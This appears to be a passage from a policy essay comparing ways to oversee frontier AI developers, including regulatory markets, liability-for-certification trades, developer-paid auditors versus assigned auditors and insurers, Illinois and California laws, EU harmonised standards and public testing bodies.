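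Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The word also has a legal meaning. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to slow down might count.

In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange had broken antitrust law when it ordered its members to cut their private telephone and telegraph lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker, and refused to tell him why. The court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse it from giving Silver reasons and a hearing. A private AI body could treat a small developer just as arbitrarily, so a law that allowed it to coordinate a slowdown should also require it to publish its reasons and allow appeals to a government agency.

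### Hadfield's regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would have several private regulators compete for developers' business, an arrangement she calls "regulatory markets". She developed it in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. It has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might decide, for example, how often a model may give an amateur working instructions for a biological weapon.
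2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem likely to achieve that outcome. American bills call these independent verification organisations.
3. Every developer must choose one of them and pay for its oversight.
4. The private regulators compete to find better or cheaper ways of reaching the goal.
5. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the goal.

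Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and engineers would write the tests. Competition would give a private regulator a reason to replace an outdated test within weeks. But a regulator can attract clients by being lenient as well as by being good, and only the government's monitoring in the fifth step would prevent that leniency.

Monitoring works well when failures are common. A government could compare two companies that certify self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. If a careful regulator's clients ran a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and a careless regulator's clients ran a 2% risk, both regulators would probably have clean records after ten years.

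The government could instead test the regulators directly. American medical laboratories regularly have to analyse samples whose contents the sender already knows. Similarly, an agency could give each private regulator a model with a hidden fault and see which regulators find it.

Several legislatures have taken up versions of the idea other than the FRONTIER Act. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the model (LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

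### Ball's trade of certification for legal protection

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A public body would license private organisations to write safety standards, and a developer could ask one of them for certification. That organisation would audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model.

*Liability for misuse of models* stresses that the protection covers only misuse by customers. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer, but it still could if the model attacked the hospital without anyone telling it to. Ball would also withhold protection from a developer that was reckless or deceitful, and let the government revoke a careless certifier's licence.

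Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. If certification cost $20 million a year, a developer that expected lawsuits over misuse to cost it $60 million would apply, but one that expected them to cost $5 million would not. American courts have not settled how far a developer is responsible for what its customers do, so the protection might turn out to be worth very little.

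Victims would bear the cost, since the criminal who attacked the hospital is unlikely to have any money. They would give up compensation after an attack for a better chance of preventing one, which is worthwhile only if the certifiers are strict.

Milder versions keep the victim's right to sue. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken proper care unless the victim proved otherwise (Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*). Connecticut's certificates would also help a company in court without fully protecting it. SB 813, a California bill that Fathom supported, would have shielded developers from lawsuits, but it failed in 2026.

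### What an auditor gains by passing a client

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its own checker. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks this is the schemes' main flaw, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates why.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $25 million a year, and the auditor finds that a new model doesn't meet the standard. If the auditor fails the model, it will lose the developer's business and the $25 million. If it passes the model, there is a 2% chance that a disaster will follow and the auditor will have to pay a $100 million penalty, so the expected cost of passing is $2 million. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore pass the model, and would still pass it as long as the chance of the penalty was below 25%.

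At a 2% risk, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 billion to outweigh $25 million in fees. A firm that depends on those fees would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

Now suppose the developer pays the same $25 million to an insurer, which would owe $2 billion if the disaster happened. At the same 2% odds, the insurer's expected payout is $40 million. It would lose $15 million on average by insuring the model as it stands, so it has reason to refuse or to demand repairs. If repairs reduced the risk to 0.5%, the expected payout would fall to $10 million, and the insurer could make a profit.

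| | Auditor whom the developer chooses | Auditor whom an agency assigns at a fixed fee | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from failing the model | $25 million | Nothing | $25 million |
| Expected loss from wrongly passing it | $2 million | $2 million | $40 million |
| Cheaper choice | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The middle column shows that auditors can have a reason to be strict without insuring anyone. Assigning auditors at a fixed fee removes most of their incentive to please the client.

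The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, they assigned auditors to some of them at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the change in who paid the auditors.

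Repeat checks are harder for frontier AI because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The market is also much smaller, with so few frontier developers that a specialised auditor might get a third of its income from one of them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s the companies that sell bonds have paid for most ratings, and a seller who expects a poor rating from one agency can try another. Regulators also gave the ratings legal force by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this arrangement the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

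Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of those Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 complex debt securities, many based on mortgages, and found that a leading rating agency had often given AAA ratings to a larger share of a security than its own model supported. The securities with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The agencies may have been honestly wrong about the housing market, since many investors also assumed that prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But a faulty model can't explain why the agency departed from that model in its clients' favour.

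Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $860 million in 2017. Penalties imposed seven or more years after a rating are unlikely to influence an analyst who is under immediate pressure to keep a client.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law replaced the board with a study, and companies that sell bonds still choose who rates them. A legislature that wants to assign auditors to AI developers should therefore do so from the start, before auditors and developers have a profitable arrangement to defend.

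### Insurers as inspectors

LawAI would replace auditors chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would have money at stake. Insurers can also have more reason than their customers to prevent harm. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours' houses, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection, while the owner benefits only from the protection of their own house (LawAI).

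But an insurer doesn't have to make anyone safer. In the example, it could charge $45 million and let the developer release the model unchanged. The higher price would encourage repairs only if the insurer could tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers usually can't see whether a company's claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without learning to verify how well their customers controlled it.

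AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban frontier AI, even though Congress had never voted for a ban.

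The hardest objection is that an insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer worth $10 billion has an expected loss of only $10 million.

American law requires the owner of each large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must together contribute up to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan for AI, in which developers would share liability for one another's catastrophes. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors, and they might insure themselves jointly, as many large American law firms do.

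The nuclear industry started to police itself after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, scores them in confidence and passes the scores to the industry's insurer. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. The next year the institute's president wrote to the company's board that managers were failing to fix the plant's problems, and the company's two top executives soon left. This is good evidence that an industry body can be tough on a member, although the government had already shut the plant when he wrote.

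Compulsory insurance also conflicts with Ball's scheme. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, the developer's insurer won't have to pay for misuse and has no reason to worry about it. A legislature would have to choose between the two methods for each kind of harm.

### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to describe how they use outside evaluators and report how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual outside audits from 2026.

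Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of frontier AI developers. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor each year. A developer that passes that threshold later has 90 days to hire one.

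The auditor must have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It must assess whether the developer is substantially complying with the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

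TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". It has a point, because the state doesn't license the auditors or define how dangerous a model must be to fail. The audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, however weak that framework is.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour. The published reports may therefore matter more than the fines, since customers and journalists could see which developers had ignored their auditors. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the ban on conflicts of interest will be hard to interpret if it doesn't cover the fee.

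### Who authorises private rule-makers

Private experts who only check facts need little authority, but if they make rules that bind other people, somebody has to give them the right to do so.

In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry fix wages and hours for the rest, objecting that Congress had given companies power over their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because producers could only propose prices and a government commission made the final decision. Hassabis's original plan similarly included federal oversight, but the three developers now want to run a body alone. Other developers may choose whether to join, and the body has no right to give them orders.

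The European Union relies on private rule-makers more openly. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, officials must presume that a company following it is obeying the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Act allows similar standards for general-purpose models, whose developers use the code of practice for now.

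Companies don't have to use these standards, but proving compliance another way costs more and is less certain. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore warned in 2021 that standards committees would do much of the real rule-making. Large companies can afford to send engineers to these meetings for years. Consumer groups and trade unions may attend and comment but have no vote at European level.

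Unelected engineers on such a committee may have to decide, for example, whether a hiring program should be allowed to make more errors for women than for men.

The EU has some safeguards. The Commission can reject a standard, or write its own specifications if the committees fail to produce an adequate one. Governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Even so, people normally had to pay to read them until 2024, when the court ruled that the public interest required free access to a group of toy safety standards.

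Private drafting hasn't been quick either. In 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The committees missed this deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties that depended on the standards. The EU's experience weakens the claim that private experts will always keep up with the technology, though government agencies can be slow as well.

Nguyen and colleagues also expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept safety standards from an American body that American companies pay for, so they would reserve seats for those governments. They would fund the writing of standards entirely from outside the industry. Developers then couldn't threaten to withdraw their money over a standard they disliked, though someone else would have to provide the funds. Developers could still pay for shared testing equipment, while institutions with a record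 of serving the public did the testing.

### Checks for public bodies

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine other fields, including nuclear safety and the life sciences. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the model tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's weights and inner workings. These tests involve severe dangers and sensitive information, and verifying a developer's claims is expensive. They would leave audits of a company's management and security mainly to private firms under public supervision, along with tests that involve only sending a model questions and reading its answers.

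Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for public testing. A private tester can ask a model how to build one but may not know whether the answer is right, because the correct details are secret. Scientists at the US Department of Energy do know, and they have tested Anthropic's models for this danger. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose that a small group with security clearance tell evaluators about new threats, but that intelligence agencies not write the tests.

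Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that even where private verifiers do most of the checking, government still has to set binding minimum requirements for every developer and decide who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. Careless competitors can ignore a voluntary standard, and insurers can't price a risk until the law establishes who would have to pay.

A public agency would also need enough engineers to repeat some of the private auditors' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the pollution measurements. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Governments that hope to avoid the expense of technical staff by relying on private auditors would still have to hire many.
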